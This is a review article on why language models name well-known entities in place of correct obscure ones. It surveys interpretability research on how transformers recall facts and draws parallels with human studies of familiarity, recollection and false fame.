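# Why language models substitute familiar entities for unfamiliar ones when recalling facts

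## What substitution is and how a language model recalls a fact

Large language models answer many factual questions using traces of facts that training left in their parameters, without consulting any source. Some of these answers are fluent but false, and researchers call them hallucinations. In one recurring pattern, the model names a well-known person, work or place instead of the correct, lesser-known one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write.

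Such an error is a substitution, in which a better-known entity (any named thing, such as a person, place, work or organisation) replaces the less-known one that fits the facts or the prompt. The Karpathy answer is also a fabricated attribution, a false statement that assigns a work, saying, deed or property to an entity. Not every fabricated attribution is a substitution, since a model can also credit someone with a paper that doesn't exist.

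An obvious explanation is that the name appeared often enough in training for the model to recognise it, but the model stored few facts about the entity with that name and fills the gap with something famous. Testing this explanation requires knowing how a model recalls a fact correctly and where in that process the familiar entity enters.

### Where the familiar entity gets in

A model can substitute an entity in its answer without changing the question, as when it names a famous director for a film by an obscure one. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players, and measured each entity's popularity by its links to Wikipedia pages in different languages. Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, named an entity more popular than the correct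 one. The pattern varies considerably by subject. For birthplaces, the median wrong city had 186 links and the median correct city had 75. For films, the wrong director was typically more obscure than the right one, with a median of 5 links compared with 21. Ni and colleagues also describe errors that come more from association than from popularity, such as naming a film's producer as its director.

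When substitution happens in the question, the model treats a rare name as a similar famous one, so its reply may be true of the wrong entity. There is less evidence for this form. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) describes a related hazard, "name regularity bias", in which a model classifies a name by its surface pattern and so mistakes a real surname for, say, a substance because it looks like the name of one. However, models do not always confuse similar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that an internal signal for unknown names in Google's Gemma 2 model was active for "Michael Joordan" and for the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

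The last place substitution can occur is in reading a text, when the prompt supplies the right entity, or a condition that singles it out, but the model gives one it has stored instead. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested something close to this with questions about scientists in which one constraint decided between the candidates. The errors followed learned links between a scientist and an institution, award, role or field, and these links overrode the constraint. Fame alone did not explain the errors, because every model setting made fewer of them when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. "Better-known" may therefore be too imprecise a description of the substituted entity in some of these cases.

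Substitution, in which a familiar entity displaces another, differs from a plain guess, in which the model relies almost entirely on the form of the sentence. For example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, and it continued with "pickleball". The model had no information about any Michael Batkin, but the sentence required a sport. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the parallel example of "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", completed with "Portland".

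It is hard to tell a substitution from a guess by the output alone. Only about 13% of GPT-3.5's wrong birthplaces in the basketball set were distinct answers, so the model kept repeating the same cities. A big city given in place of a small home town meets the definition of a substitution, but the model may have had no stored information about the player and guessed a likely city. Telling the two apart requires examining the model's internal computation to see whether the answer depended on the name in the question.

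### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The GPT-2 model in the early recall studies has 48 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32.

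Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention and a feedforward block, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions in the text through many attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, collects information from them in proportion to those weights, and writes the result to the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It behaves somewhat like a lookup table, in which certain patterns in the incoming vector cause it to add certain content.

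Neither component overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to the vector, so that at every position

new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output.

The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because that vector is a sum, each score is also a sum of contributions from individual heads and feedforward blocks, apart from a rescaling step. A wrong word can therefore get the highest score if enough small contributions favour it, even when no single component makes a large error.

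Attention in these models draws only on the text so far, so the layers process a name near the start of a question without any information from the words that follow it.

### One fact, step by step

Cheang and colleagues use the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of" as their running example. The subject is Barack Obama, the relation is place of birth, and the attribute to be recalled is Honolulu. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of how a model recalls such an attribute, based on a study of GPT-2 and the larger open model GPT-J on about 1,200 queries each.

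Early layers enrich the subject by building up a vector at its last token, "Obama", that holds many things about the man. This vector is called the subject representation. Because attention looks only backwards, the vector can't depend on the words "was born" that come after it, so it has to suit any question that might follow. Geva and colleagues translated such vectors into vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the later layers, the share was close to half. For the American football player Joe Montana, the list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". When they switched off ten consecutive early feedforward blocks in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%, while switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. The vector for Obama would probably include Honolulu, and also Chicago, which is often mentioned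 with him.

Attention in the middle layers then carries information to the last position, the final "of", where the model predicts the next word. To find out when, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. So information about the request for a birthplace reaches the last position before information about Obama does.

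Finally, the upper layers extract the attribute. The vector at the last position acts as a query to select the city of birth from everything stored about Obama. Cheang and colleagues present this as a separate step after the transport. In the original account the two are harder to separate, because the attention heads that fetch the subject's information often pick out the answer at the same time. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the eventual answer was the top token in at least one attention update to the last position, compared with 31.3% for feedforward updates. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens readable from the subject representation, so selecting it is a substantial operation with many chances to produce Chicago instead.

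The emphasis on the last token of the name comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The method, a form of activation patching, runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts Seattle. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability of Seattle falls. In the restored run, they keep the noise but return a single internal vector to its clean value. If the probability of Seattle rises again, that vector carried information that helped produce the prediction. Over 1,000 facts, feedforward blocks in the middle layers had their largest effect at the last token of the subject, where they restored 6.6 percentage points of probability on average, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Meng and colleagues concluded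 that these blocks store the facts, and they showed that changing the weights of one block could make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The broad outline has held up on newer models. *Do I Know This Entity?* found a similar circuit in Gemma 2, where early heads gather a name into its last token and later heads move attributes to the end of the prompt. The evidence is much weaker for the idea that a fact is stored in one particular place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that knowing the layer where tracing locates a fact doesn't help in choosing which layer to edit to replace it. Successful editing therefore supports the storage claim much less than it had seemed to.

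In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process a name for the model to give the right attribute, using 2,000 facts for each of two models. This processing finished early, around layer 5 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. It took several steps and often skipped layers in between. For about 80% of the facts, a longer route through deeper layers gave the same answer when the usual route was unavailable. It is still unknown whether models ever use these alternative routes when researchers don't interfere with their processing.

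The components that contribute most to recall also differ between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of early feedforward blocks in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Their main results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 100 facts per model, so the contrast may differ in larger models.

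The revision that suggests most about substitution comes from *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), which found that several independent contributions add up to produce the answer. Some attention heads read from the subject and promote facts about it whatever the question asks. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still promotes "basketball". Other heads read from the relation and promote many suitable answers whoever the subject is, so a question about a country raises the scores of many countries. The correct answer usually scores highest because both kinds of head promote it. By the same reasoning, Chicago should also score highly when the question is about Obama's birthplace, because it is linked to Obama and is a city. When a fact depends on a further condition, that condition adds another contribution. For facts that hold only in a given year,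 *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two parallel routes in four open models. The year shapes the subject representation and also reaches the last position directly, and the effects of the two routes add up.

Geva et al., Hochman et al. and Choe et al. selected prompts that the model answered correctly, and Chughtai et al. required the correct answer to be among the ten top-scoring tokens, so their findings describe only successful recall. Cheang et al. extended the analysis to errors and found that false answers that depend strongly on the subject, which they call associated hallucinations, pass through much the same stages as true ones.

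### Probes, features and interventions

Much of the evidence on recognition and recall comes from a few tools besides patching, which support claims of different strength. One is the linear probe. Researchers record a model's internal vectors on many labelled examples, such as correct and incorrect answers, and fit a weighted sum of each vector's numbers to predict the label. If the probe works, the vectors contain information related to the label. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may detect something that only correlates with the label. Cheang and colleagues argue that probes for truthfulness have this second problem and mostly detect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge about the subject.

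A sparse autoencoder breaks an internal vector into parts that people can try to name. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of directions from a very large collection. Its training penalises each active direction, so only a few are active on any one token. Many of these directions respond to something recognisable, such as a place, a topic or a type of phrase, and researchers call them features. Ferrando and colleagues found some features in Gemma 2 that are active almost exclusively on names the model can answer questions about.

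Researchers use steering to test what a feature does. They add a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream during a run, or remove the direction, and observe how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered Sacramento.

Famous names occur more often in training text, have more facts attached to them, and produce stronger recognition signals. If a recognition feature tends to be active when a model makes things up, the feature could be the cause, or both could result from how often the name appeared in training. A steering experiment can tell these explanations apart because it changes only the feature and keeps the name and the question fixed. Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random features at the same strength,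 to check that the effect did not come from disturbing the model's activations in general.

However, the pushes in that study were about twice the size of the residual stream, and Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions to get interesting effects. Such experiments show that a feature can change the answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much it contributes when the model runs normally. Null results are also ambiguous, because if most facts have a backup route, as Hochman and colleagues found, a model may keep answering correctly after losing a part it normally relies on.

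### Popularity as a stand-in for training frequency

How often an entity appears in a model's training data should affect both recognition and recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references rises along an S-shaped curve with the size of the model and the frequency of the topic in training data. At the bottom of the curve, models make plain guesses, fabricating references from a template. Most companies do not release their training data, so researchers usually use a public measure of popularity instead, most often Wikipedia page views.

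How well page views stand in for mentions in the training text depends heavily on which entities are compared. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) could check this directly because the OLMo models' full training text, some 7.4 trillion tokens, is public. The study counted mentions of 2,000 entities in that text and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by page views. It measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

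| Entities compared | Rank correlation of page views with mentions in training text |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.76 |
| The most-mentioned 1,000 | 0.41 |
| The least-mentioned 1,000 | 0.10 |

The overall figure somewhat overstates how well the measure works, because the sample includes only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned entities of each of five types. Among the rarely mentioned people, the correlation was practically zero. Other checks gave widely varying results. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between popularity and frequency for 525 concepts in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, whereas *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.35 between page views and mentions in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

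Page views therefore distinguish famous entities from obscure ones reasonably well, but they cannot rank the obscure ones by popularity. If a study that uses page views finds no effect of popularity among little-known entities, the reason may only be that page views don't measure popularity in that range.

### Recognition and retrieval as separate processes

The three-step account explains where the content of an answer comes from, but not what determines whether a chat model answers or declines. A recognition signal, which marks a name as known, may allow the model to answer, and a retrieval process may then supply the answer. One result from Hochman and colleagues hints that one can happen without the other. They tried to decode the entity's full name from the vectors along the path to an attribute, and succeeded for only 12.9% of the paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, even though the models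 reached the right attribute. A better decoder might recover the name more often.

If recognising a name and retrieving a fact are separate processes, each can fail while the other works. A model might recognise a name, retrieve nothing useful and answer anyway. It might have stored the fact but decline to answer because it did not recognise the name. Or it might recognise the name but retrieve the wrong fact.

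If a model fabricates attributions because it recognizes a name without retrieving the facts about it, then strengthening the recognition signal on an unknown name should make the model invent an answer instead of refusing, and weakening the signal on a half-known name should make it refuse again. If a strong but wrong association is responsible, the false answer should depend on the subject representation much as a true one does, and cutting the flow of information from the name should change the answer. Both explanations can hold for the same error, since recognition can explain why the model answered and association can explain why it gave that particular name.

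## Familiarity and recollection in human memory

Psychologists have long distinguished between recognising something and retrieving facts about it. In an influential account, two processes contribute to recognition. Familiarity is the sense of having met something before, without any detail of when or where, and recollection retrieves those details. *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, 2002) reviews thirty years of research on such models. Research on human memory suggests ways to test whether either process can occur without the other in language models, and it shows how measures of the two processes can mislead.

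### Familiarity without identification

The standard example comes from *Recognizing* (Mandler, 1980). A passenger on a bus sees a man and is sure of having seen him before, but can't say who he is. The passenger searches memory by trying out contexts, such as work or television, and eventually realises that the man is the butcher from the supermarket. The sense of knowing him came first, but wasn't enough to identify him. A later review, *Familiarity breeds attempts* (Mandler, 2008), describes this as the difference between knowing "that" one has met something and knowing "what" it is.

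Mandler attributed the two processes to different kinds of learning. Repeated exposure to a face or a word strengthens the links among its own parts, so the next encounter matches the stored pattern more easily and feels more familiar. Linking the face or word to other things, such as a shop or a profession, creates paths that a later search of memory can follow. On this account, a name that someone hears often but never in an informative context should become familiar without becoming easier to identify.

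Early evidence came from Mandler, Pearlstone and Koopmans, who asked people to sort unrelated words into categories of their own choosing. People who used more categories later recalled more words, as earlier research had found. The number of categories also explained some of the variation in recognition scores, which it should not have done if recognition depended on familiarity alone. According to Mandler's 2008 review, the share it explained rose from 7% to 46% over five weeks. The explanation was that familiarity fades, so people increasingly recognise a word by retrieving it. Mandler wrote the combined chance of recognition as F + R − FR, where F is the chance of accepting an item through familiarity and R is the chance of accepting it through retrieval. People with amnesia seemed to have lost mainly the ability to retrieve, since they could often respond to an item's familiarity but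 did badly on tasks that required retrieval.

People can also attribute familiarity to the wrong cause, because the feeling doesn't indicate where it came from. In a 1989 experiment that Mandler describes, Jacoby and Whitehouse showed a word just before the same word appeared in a recognition test. When the preview was too brief to notice, people were more likely to claim falsely that they had studied the word. When they could see the preview, they made this mistake less often. Jacoby and Whitehouse concluded that people discount familiarity when they know its source. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) found that people can also mistake the familiarity of a recently read name for fame.

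Familiarity has a narrower meaning in memory research than in everyday use. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, use the word for the sense of having met a particular dog before, and exclude the general knowledge that it is a dog. Most experiments test words or pictures that participants saw earlier the same day. These tests depend on how much the recent exposure adds to an item's existing familiarity, and it adds relatively more for rare words than for common ones. When a language model recognises a name, it draws on all its training text, which is closer to lifelong exposure than to a study list, so the laboratory findings may not apply directly to language models.

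### Process dissociation

Most recognition judgements could involve either process, so researchers need a way to estimate how much each contributes. Larry Jacoby published the best-known method, the process-dissociation procedure, in 1991. *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure* (Yonelinas and Jacoby, 1996) describes the first experiment. Participants read one list of words and then heard a second list, which they tried to remember. The test mixed words they had read, words they had heard and new words.

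In the inclusion condition, participants accepted any word from either list. In the exclusion condition, they accepted only heard words, and the instructions told them to reject any word they could recollect seeing. A seen word would therefore get a "yes" under exclusion only if it felt familiar and the participant could not recollect where it came from. If R is the probability of recollecting a seen word and F the probability that it feels familiar enough to accept, then

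inclusion = R + (1 − R)F

exclusion = (1 − R)F.

Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives R. If participants accept 70% of the seen words under inclusion and 30% under exclusion, then R = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and F = 0.30 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50. These participants recollect 40% of the words, and half the words feel familiar enough to accept.

In *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence*, Yonelinas (2001) applied the procedure to words that people had processed for either meaning or appearance. Participants accepted 77% of the words processed for meaning under inclusion and 14% under exclusion, compared with 52% and 18% of those processed for appearance. The equations give R = 0.63 for meaning and 0.34 for appearance, while F differs less, at 0.38 and 0.27. These estimates are not corrected for guessing. Participants accepted 19% of new words under inclusion and 11% under exclusion,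 so part of the gap between the conditions reflects greater caution under exclusion.

The equations also assume that recollection and familiarity are independent, so that recollecting a word makes it neither more nor less likely to feel familiar. Other assumptions fit the same two scores of 0.70 and 0.30 but give very different values for familiarity:

| Assumed relation | Exclusion score equals | R | F |
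|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (1 − R)F | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Every recollected word is also familiar | F − R | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| No recollected word is familiar | F | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The estimate of recollection is the same in all three cases, so the dispute is mostly about F, the estimate of familiarity. Joordens and Merikle, for example, favoured the second relation.

Curran and Hintzman (1995), in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, objected that some words are more memorable than others, which makes recollection (R) and familiarity (F) positively correlated across words. Suppose half the words are easy, with R = 0.7 and F = 0.8, and half are hard, with R = 0.1 and F = 0.2. R then averages 0.40 and F averages 0.50. The expected scores are 0.61 for inclusion and 0.21 for exclusion, from which the equations recover R correctly but underestimate F at 0.35. The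 shortfall equals the covariance of R and F across words divided by 1 − R, where R is the average. A change in recollection could therefore make familiarity appear to change when it had not, or hide a real change in it.

*In defense of functional independence* (Jacoby, Begg and Toth, 1997) replied that even extremely high correlations across items have trivial effects on the estimates. The size of the effect depends heavily on how widely the items vary. In the example above they vary enormously, but if R and F each had a standard deviation of only 0.1 across words, a perfect correlation would lower the estimate of F by less than 0.02. A comparison between famous and obscure names would probably be closer to the first case, since fame should strongly affect both processes.

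Besides independence, the process-dissociation method assumes that familiarity works automatically, and this assumption is also in question. Dodson and Johnson (1996), in *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory*, found that estimates of familiarity changed with the mix of old items on the test and with whether participants could give the test their full attention. Neither should affect an automatic process.

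### Two processes or one memory strength

A rival view holds that people recognise things using a single scale of memory strength, on which strong memories feel like recollection and weaker ones feel like familiarity. The memory of the butcher on the bus would be strong enough for someone to recognise him but too weak for them to place him.

Much of the argument concerns how people trade correct recognitions against false alarms. Yonelinas and colleagues give the example of two groups who have studied some pictures. One group calls 78% of the studied pictures and 35% of new ones "old", and the other does so for 60% and 10%. The first group might have better memory or might only be more willing to say "old". To tell which, researchers ask for confidence ratings and plot correct recognitions against false alarms as they move the cut-off from "certain" to "guess". The resulting curve is called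 a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC.

If studied and new items differed only in average strength, this curve would be symmetrical. Real curves are usually lopsided, with many correct recognitions even at the strictest cut-off. On a scale that turns the symmetrical curve into a straight line with a slope of 1, real curves typically have slopes between 0.6 and 0.9, according to Yonelinas.

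In the two-process model, recollection causes the asymmetry. It either succeeds or fails, and when it succeeds it produces a confident, correct answer, so at any cut-off

correct recognitions = R + (1 − R) × (probability that familiarity exceeds the cut-off).

The single-strength model explains the same shape by letting studied items vary more in strength than new ones, which is plausible because people learn some words better than others. A slope of 0.8, for instance, would mean the spread was 1.25 times as large among studied items as among new ones. John Wixted argued in 2007 that this unequal-variance model fits the curves better.

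Wixted's position allows both familiarity and recollection to exist, provided that people add their outputs into one strength before deciding. Wixted and Squire (2010), in *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory*, also start from the view that two processes support recognition, and ask how far each depends on the hippocampus. So part of the dispute is about how people make the decision rather than whether they ever retrieve details.

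Supporters of two processes rely more on experiments in which a change affects one kind of memory but not the other. When people have very little time to respond, they lose more accuracy on relational questions, such as which list a word came from, than on whether they saw the word at all. Over short delays, however, memory for single items deteriorates faster than memory for relations. Yonelinas and colleagues argue that a single memory strength can't easily account for such opposite effects. These effects are good evidence for two processes, but they aren't conclusive, because Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering functionally independent mental processes*, showed that a single process can in principle mimic even a double dissociation, in which one change affects only the first task and another affects only the second.

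People's reports of their experience are weaker evidence. In the remember-know procedure, people say whether they remember details of studying an item or just know that they studied it. Yonelinas had 18 people study words either with full attention or while doing a number task. Dividing attention cut "remember" responses from 45% to 29% but raised "know" responses from 38% to 45%. The rise is misleading because people could answer "know" only for items they had not called "remember". Estimating familiarity as the share of those remaining items that got a "know" response gives about 0.69 with full attention and 0.63 with divided attention, a small decrease. Yonelinas found that estimates from this procedure, process dissociation and the ROC curves largely agreed, which he took as support for two processes. But Mandler, who defended the two-process account throughout, thought that a single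 dimension of strength best explained "remember" and "know" responses.

If the single-strength view applies to language models, a model's recognition signal and its ability to retrieve facts should rise together, and a name that it recognises but can't describe has middling strength. If the two-process view applies, a name could have a very strong recognition signal and almost no retrievable facts, and it should be possible to change one without the other. A correlation between recognition and recall would not show which view is right, because exposure increases both.

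### Why recognition takes less storage than recall

In theory, memory systems should also be able to recognise more than they can recall. Recall requires reproducing a whole pattern, whereas about one bit of information is enough to indicate whether the pattern is old or new.

Cortes, Greve and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory*, worked this out for a simple network of N artificial neurons, each either on or off, with a connection between every pair. The network learns M random patterns by strengthening connections between neurons that are in the same state and weakening the others. When a pattern arrives, one number, called the energy, measures how well it fits all the connections at once. The average energy is −(N + M) for a stored pattern and −M for a new one, and in both cases it varies with a standard deviation of √(2M). The two averages are N apart,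 so

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(2M).

Cortes and colleagues define capacity as the number of patterns at which this ratio falls to 1, which gives M = N²/2 for recognition. The number of patterns that a network of N neurons can recall grows only in proportion to N. This difference makes sense because the network has roughly N² connections in which to store information, and recalling a pattern takes N bits, while recognising it takes one.

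With 1,000 neurons the formula gives 500,000 recognisable patterns, but at a ratio of 1, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify about 31% of patterns. Reducing the errors to about 2% requires a ratio of 4, which lowers the capacity to N²/32, or about 31,000 patterns, still far more than the network could recall.

Human recognition seems to have a very large capacity. Cortes and colleagues cite experiments, published by Standing in 1973, in which people saw 10,000 pictures once each and later recognised most of them. The calculation applies to random patterns in a network quite unlike a transformer. In a language model, names share fragments and facts overlap, so we can't use the calculation to estimate how many names a model should recognise without being able to describe them. It does make such names likely in any system with limited storage, but experiments on language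 models are needed to find out whether they show this gap.

### The feeling of knowing

People who can't answer a question often feel that they would recognize the answer. J. T. Hart tested this feeling in *Memory and the Feeling-of-Knowing Experience* (1965). Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions, said for each one they missed whether they felt they knew the answer, and then took a multiple-choice test. They chose correctly more often when they had reported the feeling, so it carries some information about memory even when recall fails.

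The feeling of knowing may also affect whether a person keeps trying to remember. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a 2024 model of recall by Callaway and colleagues in which this feeling helps people abandon searches that are unlikely to succeed and persist with more promising ones. Mandler describes a related proposal by Richard Atkinson and James Juola for recognition tests, in which people accept an item at once if its familiarity is above a high threshold, reject it at once if its familiarity is below a low one, and search memory only in between. Mandler found little sign of quick rejections except under time pressure.

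Researchers disagree about what causes the feeling of knowing. One explanation is the familiarity of the cue, meaning the words of the question. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter tested this with arithmetic in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992). Participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer to a problem from memory and calculating it. They practised some problems many times. The experimenters then showed familiar pairs of numbers with a different operator, making problems whose answers participants had never learned. Participants still tended to choose retrieval when they had often seen the numbers, because familiarity with part of the question made them expect to remember the answer.

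Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim reached a similar conclusion with word pairs in *The Cue-Familiarity Heuristic in Metacognition* (1993). Participants learned to produce the second word, the target, when given the first. Repeating the first word with a different partner strengthened their feeling of knowing the target but did not make it easier to remember.

Asher Koriat proposed instead, in *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), that the feeling of knowing comes from the amount of partial information that comes to mind. Participants memorised short strings of letters, tried to recall them, and then rated how likely they were to recognise the full string. Their ratings rose with the number of letters they had produced, whether or not the letters were correct. On this account, the feeling is usually accurate because most of what people retrieve is correct, but wrong information also produces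 it.

These results are compatible because Reder and Ritter measured a rapid judgement made before any real search, while Koriat measured one made after an attempt at recall. They also parallel the two candidate causes of fabricated attributions in language models. Cue familiarity corresponds to recognition without retrieval, and accessibility corresponds to strong but wrong associations. A researcher could try to separate these causes by comparing equally well-known names that activate different amounts of related content.

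### People who seem familiar but remain unplaced

Vicki Bruce and Andy Young proposed in *Understanding Face Recognition* (1986) that people recognise a person in stages. One set of units stores the appearance of known faces and responds when a face matches. A match gives access to a second set, which holds biographical knowledge such as the person's occupation. People retrieve the name last, in a separate step. In this model, if the first stage succeeds and the second fails, the face seems familiar but no biographical fact is available, as with the man on the bus.

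Everyday errors follow this order. For *The Faces That Launched a Thousand Slips* (1985), Young, Hay and Ellis asked 22 people to keep diaries of their difficulties in recognising others. The diarists often reported that a person seemed familiar but they could recall nothing else about them, or that they knew someone's occupation but could not find the name. None reported recalling a person's name and nothing else about them. The diaries depend on what people noticed and chose to record, so they are better evidence of which kinds of failure occur than of how often each occurs.

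A question about a named person reverses part of this sequence by giving the name and asking for the biography, so the rule that names come last has no direct counterpart when a language model answers it. There is a counterpart to the state in which a person seems familiar but no biographical details come to mind. However, Bruce and Young's stages do not by themselves explain why someone in that state would then give another person's biography.

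## False-fame experiments in people and exposure experiments on models

When a name feels familiar but brings no facts to mind, people have to work out why it is familiar. In the late 1980s, Larry Jacoby and several colleagues found that people often wrongly conclude that the name is famous. The experimenters controlled how participants had met each name, so their false-fame experiments also suggest ways to test how exposure to a name affects a language model.

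### Famous after a day

In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko had people read aloud a list of nonfamous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, as a pronunciation task. *Intentional Forgetting Can Increase, Not Decrease, Residual Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information* (Bjork and Bjork, 2003) describes the procedure and results. Some participants took a fame test immediately, and others took it the next day. The test mixed names from the list with new nonfamous names and the names of moderately famous people, whose names participants might recognise without being able to say what those people had done. Before the test, the experimenters reminded everyone that all the names they had read aloud were nonfamous, so anyone who remembered reading a name could safely reject it.

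On the immediate test, participants called 12% of the old nonfamous names famous, compared with 21% of the new ones. After a day, the rates were 16% for old names and 8% for new ones. The explanation was that the old names still felt familiar the next day, but participants no longer remembered the reading task that had made them familiar.

The effect is a difference between old and new names, and most of the reversal after a day came from the new names. The next-day group called new names famous much less often, while the share of old names called famous was only four points higher. That group was probably more cautious in general, and familiarity kept the rate for old names from falling too.

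### Dividing attention

In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby and colleagues used a second task, rather than a delay, to weaken recollection. While reading names aloud, some participants listened for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits. The later test included famous names that 60% to 70% of students could identify as famous, such as Satchel Paige and Christopher Wren. Each nonfamous name matched a famous one in length, sex and apparent national origin.

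In the first experiment, with 64 students, the reading list contained both famous and nonfamous names, so remembering a name from the list did not help students judge whether it was famous. Students with full attention later recognised 65% of the names they had read and wrongly claimed to have read 4% of the new ones. With divided attention, the figures were 43% and 13%. Dividing attention hardly changed the fame judgements. Both groups called 25% of the old nonfamous names famous, compared with 13% or 14% of the new ones. Reading also raised the rate for famous names, from about 50% to 66%. A single reading therefore increased fame judgements by roughly as much for names that students knew nothing about as for names they might already have known.

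The reading list in the next two experiments contained only nonfamous names, and the experimenters told participants so. Recollection and familiarity therefore favoured opposite answers, as in the exclusion condition of process dissociation. One experiment divided attention during reading and the other during the fame test. The table gives the share of nonfamous names that participants called famous, with the overnight study's results for comparison.

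| Condition | Names read earlier | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight study, immediate test | 12% | 21% |
| Overnight study, test after 24 hours | 16% | 8% |
| Full attention during reading | 19% | 31% |
| Divided attention during reading | 27% | 17% |
| Full attention during the fame test | 13% | 18% |
| Divided attention during the fame test | 28% | 14% |

With full attention, participants used their memory of the list to reject old names faster than new ones. With divided attention, they lost this speed advantage and mistook old names for famous ones more often than they did new names.

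Dividing attention during reading also made participants less willing to call any name famous, so the raw rates don't show whether familiarity itself changed. Jacoby and colleagues therefore estimated the false-fame rate among the old names that participants had failed to recognise. With full attention, participants recognised 63% of the old names and missed 37%. If all the false-fame errors came from that 37%, the rate among them was 0.19 / 0.37 = 0.51. With divided attention, the same calculation gives 0.27 / 0.70 = 0.39. The rates for new names were 0.31 with full attention and 0.19 with divided attention, so reading a name raised the estimated rate by 20 percentage points in both groups.

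The exact match is probably partly luck. The recognition rates came from a separate test that only 15 people in each group took after the fame judgements. People may also check their memory less when judging fame than when asked directly whether they have seen a name. This would matter little if it affected both groups equally, as the authors assumed.

The experiment that divided attention during the fame test had a different weakness, because it excluded 11 people who missed too many digit sequences. Their fame judgements resembled those of the full-attention group. They may have been unable to stop checking whether they had seen each name, as Jacoby was when trying the task. Excluding them left people who could ignore where a name came from, which probably made the effect look stronger than it would be in people generally.

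### When the effect grows, shrinks or disappears

False fame depends heavily on whether people consider where they saw a name. Jacoby and colleagues mention that people avoid some of these errors when asked directly whether they read the name earlier. They could have remembered reading it, but did not try to while judging fame. Older adults are more susceptible, mainly because they have more trouble remembering where verbal information came from, according to the review in *The more “mental miles” traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility* (Buchli, 2026).

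Telling people to forget nonfamous names makes them more likely to mistake those names for famous ones later. Bjork and Bjork had 48 students study a list of nonfamous names and then a list of slightly famous ones. Between the lists, the experimenter told half the students that the first list was a mistake and that they should forget it. These students later called 52% of the old nonfamous names famous, compared with 36% in the group that had to keep remembering them. The two groups hardly differed on new nonfamous names, at 21% and 19%.

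A second experiment also asked students, after each judgement, whether the name had appeared earlier that day. The forgetting group answered yes for about seven in ten of their false-fame errors. They remembered seeing the name and had apparently assigned it to the famous list, so these errors don't fit the simple description of familiarity without any memory of the occasion. The overnight study had only one list, so this confusion could not occur there.

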